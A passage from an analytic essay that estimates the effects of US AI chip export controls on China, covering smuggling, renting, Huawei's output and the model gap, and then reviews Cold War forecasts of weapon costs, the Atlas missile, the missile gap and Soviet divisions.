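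A cost-exchange ratio shows what an opponent can afford to do, and Kent's was good evidence that a determined Soviet Union could cancel a large American defence. Predicting what Soviet leaders would do required knowing their aims, their fears and the influence of their armed services, none of which was in the model. Analysts of export controls on AI chips face a similar difficulty, because the effect of a control depends on how the other country responds. Kent's team could at least have tested more responses. By its own figures, to keep 70 per cent of Americans alive, the United States would have had to spend $1.33 for each dollar the Soviet Union added to the $37 billion force if that dollar went on land-based missiles, but about 49 cents if it went on bombers.

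## Estimating what chip export controls do

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China. The case for the restrictions has four steps: the rules keep certain chips from Chinese buyers, so China has less compute, so its AI models fall behind, so the United States and its allies are more secure. To judge whether the policy works, an analyst has to estimate every step, and each step has less evidence than the one before it.

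### Chips made to fit the rules

In testimony to Congress, Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS described the October 2022 rule's two limits, one on processing power and one on interconnect speed, which is how fast a chip can exchange data with other chips. In a large training run, chips with slow links spend much of their time waiting for one another. Officials score processing power by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 4,992. The limit was 4,800, but the rule restricted a chip only if it could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second.

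Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed the A800 and H800 as versions of the A100 and the newer H100 that it could legally sell in China. It kept the processing speed the same but slowed the interconnect to 400 gigabytes per second. In October 2023 the Commerce Department removed the interconnect test and added a limit on performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,370, just below the 2,400 at which restrictions began for a chip of its density.

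The H20 has only about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic power, but its memory is very fast. That helps when a model is answering users, because the chip has to reread the model's weights for each token it produces. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* suggests that the H20 may be better at this work than the H100, which Nvidia could not sell in China. The chip limits, like the compute thresholds for models, measure arithmetic, so the H20's fast memory did not count against it.

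ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's sales data to estimate how many of these chips Chinese buyers acquired legally. To add up different chips, it converted them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's.

| Chip | How Nvidia adapted it | Legal until | Sold to China | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Not adapted | October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
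| A800 | Slower links | October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | Slower links | October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | Much less arithmetic, fast memory | April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

In one year, China bought A800s and H800s equivalent to about 155,000 H100s, two and a half times the computing power of the A100s it had bought over the previous two years. The first response to the rules came from an American company rather than from China, and the US government took a year to address it.

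### Both governments change course

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), a middle-tier country such as Switzerland or Saudi Arabia could have imported chips with a combined performance score of 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s, between 2025 and 2027. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It had stopped sales of the H20 to China in April but allowed them again three months later, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The Chinese government then restricted imports of the H20.

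Much the same happened with the H200, which is similar to the H100 but has faster memory. In 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell it to China if the chips passed through the United States, where the government would collect 25 per cent. In July 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each buyer had to keep most of its allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside mainland China.

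Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation in the third quarter but said in November that it was no longer shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). China had already been refusing most deliveries. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher cited in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips. A forecast of Chinese imports based only on the American rules would have been badly wrong.

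American officials also pursued conflicting policies. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. In November 2026 the bureau issued a much stricter rule. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

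The new rule covers chips that never enter China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows advanced chips will go to a data centre providing Chinese companies with computing power above a combined score of 12 million, equivalent to only about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies, and formally withdraws most of the Diffusion Rule.

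### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk estimated how much compute China had obtained, mostly by the end of 2025, through each of four channels. The figures are in H100-equivalents, and the ranges are meant to have a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value.

| Channel | Central estimate | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 | 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 | 1,345,000 |
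| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million | 4.8 million |

The low and high totals are the sums of the figures above them, so they describe the case where all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the 90 per cent range for the total would be narrower, roughly 2.2 to 4 million. The errors are probably not quite independent, since a company that can rent chips has less need to smuggle them.

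Rented and smuggled chips together account for over three-quarters of the width of the published range, and they contribute almost equally. Companies report their legal sales, so even a large percentage error in those would hardly affect the total.

Most of the uncertainty about how many chips are smuggled comes from one input, the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists allegations covering about 280,000 H100-equivalents, half of which come from an indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro. Some of those chips may never have reached China. If 150,000 did, and investigators detect 80 per cent of smuggling, the true total is about 190,000. At 25 per cent detection it is 600,000, and at 10 per cent it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI's full simulation, which used the same kind of evidence, gave a similar range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.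 Epoch AI's central assumption of 25 per cent draws partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

Epoch AI also made an estimate from the number of Chinese dealers and the volumes they handle. Combining the two approaches gave 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the original price, according to the same report. This markup is fairly good evidence that the first step of the argument holds, because buyers would not pay so much more if they could easily get the chips elsewhere. It is also the closest figure here to a cost-exchange ratio, though it covers only one channel.

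Renting was legal until November 2026 and is even harder to count. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips in Japan, or about 37,500 H100-equivalents at 2.5 each. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that about 9 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents are available to rent, which gives an upper limit. Carnegie also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. This is better evidence than ChinaTalk's general argument that delays in sending data may prevent Chinese companies from using distant data centres for large training runs.

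ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* reached the same total, 2.8 million, by estimating how much computing Chinese AI companies need. The agreement gives only limited support for the total, because this estimate assumes that companies use 20 per cent of their chips' capacity on average. Assuming 10 per cent would roughly double the estimate.

Customs records provide a better check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses them to estimate that about 10 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72 per cent in the United States. ChinaTalk's total, excluding rented chips, is 1.8 million, or 9 per cent of 20 million.

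The most useful result of this accounting may be that the rules did not restrict the largest channel. Whether the rules cover the largest channel is a better question than how many chips cross China's border, and the November rule shows that officials came to ask it. It is hard to say whether the estimates influenced them. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) notes that a member of Congress had already introduced a bill on remote access the year before.

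### Memory and Chinese production

Huawei makes the Ascend chips that account for most of China's domestic supply. In a September 2026 report on whether Huawei will catch up with Nvidia, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million chips. Because Ascends are much weaker than Nvidia's chips, Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents of compute, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million.

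The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of that year's Ascend chips will use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 will use a slower type of memory, and the rest will depend on the stockpile or on smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output.

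Huawei's 2028 share rises to 3.2 per cent if the analyst counts memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic. Its less mature software lowers its effective share, because developers get less out of each chip than the specifications suggest.

### How earlier estimates compare with later evidence

An early report, IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, found limited smuggling and warned that it might grow, which it did. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers had brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS 2025, summary). With another year of evidence, Epoch AI estimated 169,000 for 2024, with a range of 66,000 to 440,000. The central estimate rose only a little, but the lowest figures in the earlier range now look very unlikely.

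Trade statistics, which don't depend on a guess about the detection rate, also make the lowest figures unlikely. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would have bought about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the servers may have been ordinary, though, and some may belong to cases already on Epoch AI's list.

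These estimates remain sensitive to single events. News of the Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's central estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

Estimates of Huawei's output have been both too low and too high. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cited reports that Huawei made 200,000 of its main AI chip, the Ascend, in 2024 and was aiming for 400,000. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made 800,000 in 2025. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculated that if SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, used all its advanced capacity for Ascends, it could make tens of millions of processor dies a year. The 1.5 million chips of 2026 need only about 3 million. The calculation may have been right about how many dies SMIC could make, but a die is of little use without memory. Estimating what factories could make rather than what they would make also contributed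 to the missile gap.

### The gap between Chinese and American models

The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, while the best American ones are closed. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on a broad index of test scores. In October, Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

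Other measurements give similar figures. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The gap also depends on the type of test. *How far behind are open models?* found gaps of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

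None of these figures isolates the effect of export controls. They compare open models with closed ones. Raschka found that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was also about six months behind, even though the controls do not stop Amazon from buying chips. American companies also have stronger models that they have not released. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, perhaps in data centres outside China, so the gap reflects controls with large holes in them.

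Estimating the effect of the controls requires knowing how large the gap would have been without them, which nobody can observe. The controls could account for all of a three-month gap if Chinese developers would otherwise have drawn level, or none of it if a lack of money or experience would have left them three months behind anyway. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows the gap shrinking from nearly ten months in late 2024 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. This does not show that the controls failed, because the gap might have closed completely without them. The same gap in months can also represent different gaps in capability, since models that improve twice as fast gain twice as much in three months.

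Total compute is only loosely connected to the gap between American and Chinese models. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China. If both countries used the same share of their compute to train their best model, compute in each grew 2.6-fold a year, and the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, China would reach each level of ability about fourteen months after the United States. Most measured gaps are much shorter. Chinese companies may use a larger share of their chips for training, make up part of the difference by renting compute abroad, or learn from the outputs of American models through distillation.

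Training one good model also takes only a small share of a country's compute. About 32,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in ninety days. That is little more than 1 per cent of ChinaTalk's total, and Tencent's deal in Japan alone would supply enough. The controls may therefore have more effect on how many experiments Chinese companies can run and how many customers they can serve than on how good their best model is.

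### Whether a gap improves security

The last step has been argued about but hardly measured. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium and recommends that governments know where the chips are, mainly to keep them from terrorists and small hostile states, which is a different aim from restricting a large rival. It also argues that a state close to dominating AI might provoke others to sabotage its projects, so a bigger American lead would not necessarily make anyone safer.

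Open weights also limit how much chip controls can improve security, since an attacker can download a Chinese model and run it on relatively few chips. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the Chinese model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. Delaying Chinese models by a few months still helps if defenders use the time to find and repair flaws with better models. The delay probably matters less for military uses, where the number of chips available to run models may be more important than when the best model arrives.

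### The arguments for and against

Supporters of the controls argue that chips sold to China would add to its compute without displacing domestic production. IFP, a Washington think tank, expects Huawei's output to fall well short of Chinese demand and Beijing to reserve part of the market for domestic chips whatever the United States does. It estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China would. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* says the H200 is far better for training than any Chinese chip. It also cites DeepSeek researchers who found that Huawei's best chip at the time performed 60 per cent as well as an H100.

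Critics reply that the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that China introduced its own chips faster as the controls tightened. Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Epoch AI describes how this could become self-reinforcing, as the controls push Chinese developers onto Huawei's Ascend chips, the developers find faults in the software, and Huawei fixes them. That process is unfinished. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

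China turned away H20s and H200s that it could have bought, but the controls may have caused that refusal. Washington had just cut off the H20 for three months, which gave Beijing good reason not to depend on the next chip. The refusal is therefore a weak answer to the critics, because it doesn't establish that Beijing would want self-sufficiency regardless of American policy.

The self-sufficiency argument is stronger against a ban on selling finished chips, which gives Huawei customers, than against a ban on selling HBM or chipmaking machines, which limits what Huawei can make for them. A break-even calculation of the kind Kahn and Mann recommended helps show what critics of a finished-chip ban have to believe. Suppose the United States could sell China 500,000 H200s a year, each worth about one H100-equivalent, and chose not to. To make up for the unsold chips in 2028, the ban would have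 to raise Huawei's output that year from about 1 million to 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That is hard to believe while memory is scarce. An increase of that size would be more plausible in 2030, when Huawei could make 12 to 18 million under Epoch AI's most optimistic assumptions.

Another objection is that the controls reduce Nvidia's revenue. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year, Technopolis News reports. But Colette Kress, the acting chief executive, said that a backlog of orders for newer chips would protect overall revenue. As long as Nvidia can sell everything it makes, a chip that China doesn't get goes to someone else. Nvidia would lose revenue if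 demand elsewhere weakened, or if Huawei used its protected market in China to compete with Nvidia abroad.

Critics also say that scarcity forces Chinese developers to become more efficient. Many of these developers publish their methods, so American developers can apply the same improvements to more chips and keep about the same proportional lead. This answers the objection if the goal is to stay ahead, but the controls can only delay Chinese models from reaching a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen.

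The two sides disagree most clearly about what happens to Chinese production when American chips are available. The best evidence would be Huawei's order book during a period when both governments allowed imports. If Huawei still sold every chip it could make, American sales would be adding to China's compute, as supporters of the controls say. If customers cancelled orders and Huawei cut production, the controls would have been protecting Huawei's market.

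Without such a period, the best substitute is the time after the stockpiled memory runs out and the rule on renting takes effect. Supporters should expect Huawei to make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, China's total compute to fall further behind, and the gap on private tests to widen. If Huawei instead makes several million using Chinese memory, or the gap stays the same while China's access to foreign chips shrinks, critics will have the better case.

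## Predicting weapons: cost, timing and rival forces

Like the analysts who estimate Huawei's output, nuclear planners had to forecast what a rival's factories would make. They also had to predict what their own weapons would cost and when they would be ready. Most of those forecasts were for dates long past, so they can be checked against what happened, and RAND checked some of them itself.

### What 22 weapons cost

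In *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, Marshall and Meckling (1962) studied 22 American aircraft and missiles, using data their RAND colleague Eugene Brussell had collected. For each weapon, they divided the latest available estimate of the average cost of producing one unit by the earliest estimate. A ratio of 3 means the estimate had tripled. The average ratio was 6.5, or 4.1 without one missile whose estimate had risen almost 58-fold.

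These raw ratios overstate the error. Prices rose by an average of 28 per cent between the first estimate and the last. The services also usually bought fewer weapons than planned, which raised the average cost per weapon, since that cost falls as a factory makes more of them. Correcting for this took a lot of judgement, so Brussell and the economist Robert Summers each did it separately.

| Type of weapon | Number | Raw ratio | Brussell's correction | Summers's correction |
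|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 9 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Bombers | 3 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Cargo and tanker aircraft | 4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Missiles | 6 | 17.1 | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| All | 22 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

The corrected averages put the cost of the weapons 140 to 220 per cent above the first estimates. Marshall and Meckling wrote 240 to 300 per cent, apparently because they treated the ratio as the increase. The correction may be slightly generous, since the services often cut their orders in response to rising costs.

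The error depended heavily on how much new technology a weapon required. Technical experts sorted the programmes by the size of the advance they attempted, and the average corrected ratio was 1.3 or 1.4 for small advances, 1.7 or 1.8 for medium ones and 3.4 to 5.0 for large ones. A new cargo aircraft usually had engines already flying in other planes, while missiles needed guidance computers and often engines of a kind that engineers had hardly used before.

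These differences could easily change the result of a systems analysis. Suppose a bomber force and a missile force would do the same damage, and early estimates put the cost of each at $1 billion. An analyst who trusted those estimates would judge the two equally cost-effective, although at Summers's average ratios the bombers would end up costing $2.7 billion and the missiles $4.1 billion.

The ten systems for which Marshall and Meckling had timing data also entered service late, by an average of two years. The delays ranged from about four months to five years, and development took on average 50% longer than expected. Forecasts of performance, such as speed and range, were much more accurate. The military punished contractors more for missing a performance target than for missing a date or a budget, so when engineers ran into trouble, they usually took more time and money.

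The errors mostly ran in one direction because contractors wanted their proposals accepted and the services wanted money from the Defense Department and Congress. Most contracts reimbursed a firm's costs and added a fee, so a firm lost little by bidding too low.

### What a correction factor leaves behind

If estimates are usually too low, a planner can multiply them all by a standard factor. This corrects the average error but not the differences between programmes. Among the ten most ambitious weapons, Summers's corrected ratios average 3.4 but range from 0.8 to 7.0. A planner who multiplied by 3.4 would turn an early estimate of $100 million into $340 million, while the actual cost could be $80 million or $700 million. The spread was largest for the most ambitious weapons, where planners had the least experience.

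Marshall and Meckling also complained that many predictions were impossible to score. Their main example was the claim that a weapon was "technically feasible". If this means only that the laws of physics allow the weapon, it is true of almost every proposal and does not help anyone choose between them. If it means that engineers can build the weapon at a reasonable cost within a reasonable time, nobody can refute it until the forecaster specifies both. Because engineers can usually get the same performance sooner by spending more, or spend less by accepting worse performance, a testable forecast has to state performance, cost and date together.

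Cost estimators could also avoid blame when a design changed after they had priced it, by saying that they had priced a different weapon. A guidance system that was supposed to weigh a few hundred pounds might end up weighing a ton, or a programme planned around fifteen test missiles might need forty-five. Marshall and Meckling rejected this excuse because officials had used the estimate as the price of a certain performance by a certain date. They believed that most of the error came from design changes rather than from mistakes in pricing a fixed design. If so, more careful accounting would have helped only a little.

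### Paying to find out

Burton Klein, another RAND economist, thought planners should rely less on early forecasts. In *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (1962), he described six recent fighter programmes. Four of the aircraft ended up with different engines from those planned, three with different electronics, and three with quite different military roles. Of 24 weapon projects begun since the war, only three kept the engine their designers first chose.

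Klein's remedy was to start several designs, test them early and cheaply, and choose between them later. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how quickly a developer learns. If a project costs $100 million and nobody learns anything useful until it is all spent, the planner may as well choose the design that looks best at the start. But if the first $15 million or $20 million removes much of the uncertainty, it makes sense to delay the choice. Klein thought the second case was far more common. A jet engine could run into serious trouble after its developer had spent $150 million, but testing a preliminary model for $5 million to $15 million gave a much better idea of its eventual performance than a paper study did.

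An invented example shows the possible gain from testing several designs before choosing one. Three designs each have a 50 per cent chance of working, each costs $100 million to complete, and the first $15 million shows whether a design will work. A planner who commits to one design at the start spends $100 million and has a 50 per cent chance of success. Testing all three and finishing one that works costs $130 million, and the chance that at least one works is 88 per cent. If all three fail, the planner loses only $45 million. But the example assumes that the designs fail independently, and a single unsolved problem could make all of them fail.

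Klein's evidence that developers learn steadily came from 35 predictions of completion dates in eight missile programmes. The errors shrank at a fairly constant rate as development went on, although in one programme the predictions got worse after work began. Preliminary results from 71 cost estimates for 22 weapons showed a similar pattern.

Frederic Scherer, who was studying weapons programmes at Harvard, disagreed in a comment published with Klein's paper. He guessed that less than 30 per cent of the overruns his group had studied came from unforeseeable and unavoidable technical trouble. He attributed the rest to estimates written to sell a programme, deliberate changes of plan, shortages of money and slow decisions. One fighter had been through four engines, but officials had known from the start that they might use any of them. Scherer also warned that parallel projects would spread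 the best engineers too thinly and give managers more choices than they could handle.

Klein replied that a problem can look foreseeable afterwards even if it wasn't at the time. He also asked which officials had known how much to discount each estimate. That is a good answer to the 30 per cent figure, which was only a guess, but it does not address another of Scherer's points: early tests are good at showing whether a device will work, but not how reliable it will be, what it will cost to run or whether the military will still want it. Klein's method is useful only for questions that a cheap test can answer. For those questions, it makes Alchian's advice to buy variety more practical, because it calls for variety at the stage when variety is cheapest.

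### Easier weapons in the 1960s

The Pentagon reorganised its planning in the 1960s, and cost forecasts became somewhat more accurate. Harman and Henrichsen (1970), in *A Methodology for Cost Factor Comparison and Prediction*, compared the accuracy of cost estimates from the 1950s and the 1960s. They examined how the ratio of actual to estimated cost varied with the number of months between the estimate and the first delivery, and with the size of the technical advance the weapon required. A few RAND engineers scored that advance on a scale of roughly 0 to 20.

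In one version of Harman and Henrichsen's model, the typical ratio fell from 1.40 in the 1950s to 1.20 in the 1960s. Both figures are lower than Marshall and Meckling's, partly because they include estimates made late in development. But the typical programme of the 1960s was shorter and less ambitious, with an average score of 8.9 for technical advance compared with 12.2 in the 1950s. For programmes of the same length and difficulty, Harman and Henrichsen found no significant improvement. The forecasts seem to have improved mainly because the Pentagon was attempting easier programmes. Another version of the model showed no difference in the ratio between the typical programmes of the two decades.

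An earlier, more encouraging RAND analysis had found that cost estimates in the 1960s were about 25 per cent less optimistic. Harman and Henrichsen reached a different conclusion mainly because they had newer cost figures, especially for the F-111 fighter-bomber and the C-5A transport. The earlier analysis had included some programmes before all their overruns appeared.

Harman and Henrichsen also showed how to present a forecast with its uncertainty. Their example was an imaginary fighter with an estimated cost of $1 billion, a score of 12 for technical advance and 42 months of development ahead. Based on aircraft of the 1960s, their best guess was an overrun of $290 million, with a range of $130 million to $480 million. If the fighter was six months late, the top of the range rose to $500 million. Even if the model is right, about a third of such programmes should fall outside the range,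 because it covers only one standard error on each side. An official who saw these figures would at least know not to choose between two fighters because one looked $100 million cheaper.

### A missile that could afford to miss

Bruno Augenstein, an engineer at RAND, made a much more successful forecast in February 1954. The Air Force already had a small programme to develop Atlas, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) with a range of about 5,000 miles. Its headquarters staff had resisted speeding the programme up in 1951 and 1952, partly because they expected the missile to take another decade (Gainor 2011, *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*). Atlas was supposed to land within about 1,500 feet of its target, because an atomic bomb that missed by more would often leave the target standing. The guidance systems of the time were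 far less accurate than that.

The first hydrogen device, which the United States exploded in November 1952, weighed 82 tons, too much for any missile to carry. But RAND's physicists worked closely with the Atomic Energy Commission, and according to Hounshell, Augenstein saw data suggesting that later bombs would be more powerful and more compact than anyone had expected. He concluded that a missile carrying a megaton-range bomb would be a formidable weapon even if it was not very accurate.

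The formula given earlier for attacks on bomber bases shows how much difference this made. The radius within which a blast destroys a target grows with the cube root of the explosive yield. Scaling from the half-megaton bomb in that example, a one-megaton bomb would wreck an unsheltered aircraft from about 21,900 feet away, and a 20-kiloton atomic bomb from about 6,000 feet. If half of all missiles land within three nautical miles of the target, then:

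- the chance of success with the atomic bomb is 1 − 0.5^((6,000/18,200)²), or about 7 per cent;
- the chance with the megaton bomb is 1 − 0.5^((21,900/18,200)²), or about 63 per cent.

A committee led by the mathematician John von Neumann was reviewing the Air Force's missiles at the time, and Hounshell writes that Augenstein's report was important to its work. The committee recommended going ahead at once. An article in the online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG) says the accuracy requirement was relaxed to between two and three nautical miles, which also allowed a smaller and lighter missile. In March 1954 the Air Force made the ICBM a high priority. Atlas first flew in 1957 and entered service in 1959.

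Augenstein's assumptions also held up. American tests that began in March 1954 confirmed that light, powerful hydrogen bombs were possible. The chemist George Kistiakowsky later told President Eisenhower's science adviser, in *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Killian*, that such warheads, "predicted but doubted four years ago, are now a reality". He added that guidance errors of less than a mile were in sight, which would more than meet the relaxed accuracy requirement.

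This forecast was easier than most because it depended largely on one uncertain fact, the weight of a bomb, which tests settled within months. The rest was well-understood physics, and the margin was so large that moderate errors would not have mattered. Augenstein shares the credit for Atlas with von Neumann, who was already telling Air Force officers about the new bombs. It also helped that Augenstein's conclusion did not depend on an accurate price, because missiles had the worst cost record in Marshall and Meckling's data.

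Few others had seen the change coming. Marshall and Meckling admitted that around 1950 "we did not foresee our own development of hydrogen warheads" or what it would mean for ballistic missiles. The Air Force had instead put much of its effort into winged missiles with jet engines. It abandoned one of these, the Navaho, in 1958 and kept another, the Snark, in service only from 1959 to 1961. Even with a perfect estimate of the Navaho's cost, the Air Force would not have known that the ballistic missile was about to make it obsolete.

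### The missile gap

The Soviet Union also flew its first ICBM in 1957, and many Americans feared that it would soon have far more than the United States. According to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), American agencies disagreed widely in 1960 about how many the Soviet Union would have ready to fire. The table compares their forecasts with what intelligence analysts later believed the Soviet Union had.

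| Source of the figure | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy forecast | 50 | 200 |
| CIA forecast | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force forecast | 200 | 700 |
| Later estimate | 10–25 (September 1961) | 105–120 (October 1963) |

The CIA's forecast for 1961 was six to fifteen times the later estimate, and even the lowest forecast was at least double it. A memorandum of 6 September 1961, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, still gave an official estimate of 50 to 100 launchers, though it said this was probably too high. Individual agencies' views ranged from "a few" to 125. Later that month, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), also published by the Office of the Historian, lowered the estimate to 10 to 25 and attributed the change to new information. According to Weapons and Warfare, this information probably came from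 photographs taken by the Corona spy satellites, which flew several successful missions from that summer, and from documents about troubles in the missile programme supplied by Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West.

Intelligence analysts knew their forecasts were uncertain. The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* describes three possible Soviet programmes, which seem to correspond to the three forecasts in the table. The analysts estimated when each would threaten American cities and bomber bases. The fastest would have let the Soviet Union severely damage most of the bomber bases by mid-1961. Giving a range was sensible, but it gave false reassurance because the true figure was below the whole range.

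The analysts had little direct evidence of how many missiles the Soviet Union was deploying, so they relied heavily on what it could build if it tried. They also made too little allowance for delay. In 1963 intelligence analysts blamed the interruption in Soviet deployment mainly on technical problems, including trouble with a new missile called the SS-8, according to another estimate published by the Office of the Historian. That October, the Soviet Union still had fewer launchers than the CIA had expected it to have by mid-1961, which put it more than two years behind the CIA's schedule. American weapons were typically about two years late as well. An analyst who had assumed that Soviet engineers would have the same difficulties as American ones would have come much closer.

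The forecasts also matched the interests of the services that made them. The Air Force, which operated the American bombers and ICBMs, gave the highest figures, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. But since the Army and Navy forecasts were also too high, self-interest cannot explain the whole error.

No standard correction to forecasts of Soviet missile numbers would have worked for long. American officials predicted too many missiles around 1960 and too few later in the decade, as Albert Wohlstetter showed. A planner who had learned from the missile gap to divide every forecast by three would have made the later errors worse. A standard correction would have suited weapon costs better, because those estimates were usually too low.

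The error mattered because it made the danger to American bombers look immediate. The CIA expected 150 Soviet missiles by mid-1961, about as many as Wohlstetter and Hoffman had thought could destroy most of the bomber force. Measures such as quicker take-off were still useful against a smaller threat, but there was more time to carry them out. Correcting the estimate did not bring American plans down to the Soviet level. At the end of 1963, officials were still choosing among forces of a thousand or more Minuteman missiles.

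### The 175 divisions

Another famous error concerned forces that already existed. In the 1950s Western officials commonly said that the Soviet army had 175 divisions, while NATO could use about 25 in central Europe. On those figures, NATO had little hope of stopping an invasion without nuclear weapons.

Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith's *How Much Is Enough?* describes how Pentagon analysts came to doubt this in the early 1960s. The Soviet army had roughly two million soldiers, while the American army had about one million and could field only sixteen divisions. If both armies were organised in similar ways, that meant about 11,000 soldiers for each Soviet division and more than 60,000 for each American one, including everyone who trained, supplied and commanded it. Either the Soviet Union ran its army far more efficiently, or a Soviet division was very different from an American one.

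The analysts found that many of the 175 divisions had only a few officers and soldiers and some equipment, and that reservists would fill them in wartime. Even a full Soviet division was much smaller than an American one with its supporting troops. When the analysts compared soldiers, tanks and artillery instead of divisions, they concluded that the two alliances were roughly equal on the ground in Europe. Critics thought this too favourable to NATO, because the Soviet Union could call up its reservists quickly. That was a better argument to have than the one about 175 divisions, because it was about how many troops could fight and how soon.

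Analysts miscounted divisions much as they had misjudged cost and missiles, by treating a plan or a label as if it were the thing itself. Estimators priced a weapon's first design, although engineers would almost certainly change it. Intelligence agencies projected a missile programme that the Soviet Union could have carried out but did not, and NATO's planners counted divisions that existed largely on paper. The division count was by far the easiest of these to check, because it took only a few totals and simple arithmetic.

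### Asking experts about the distant future

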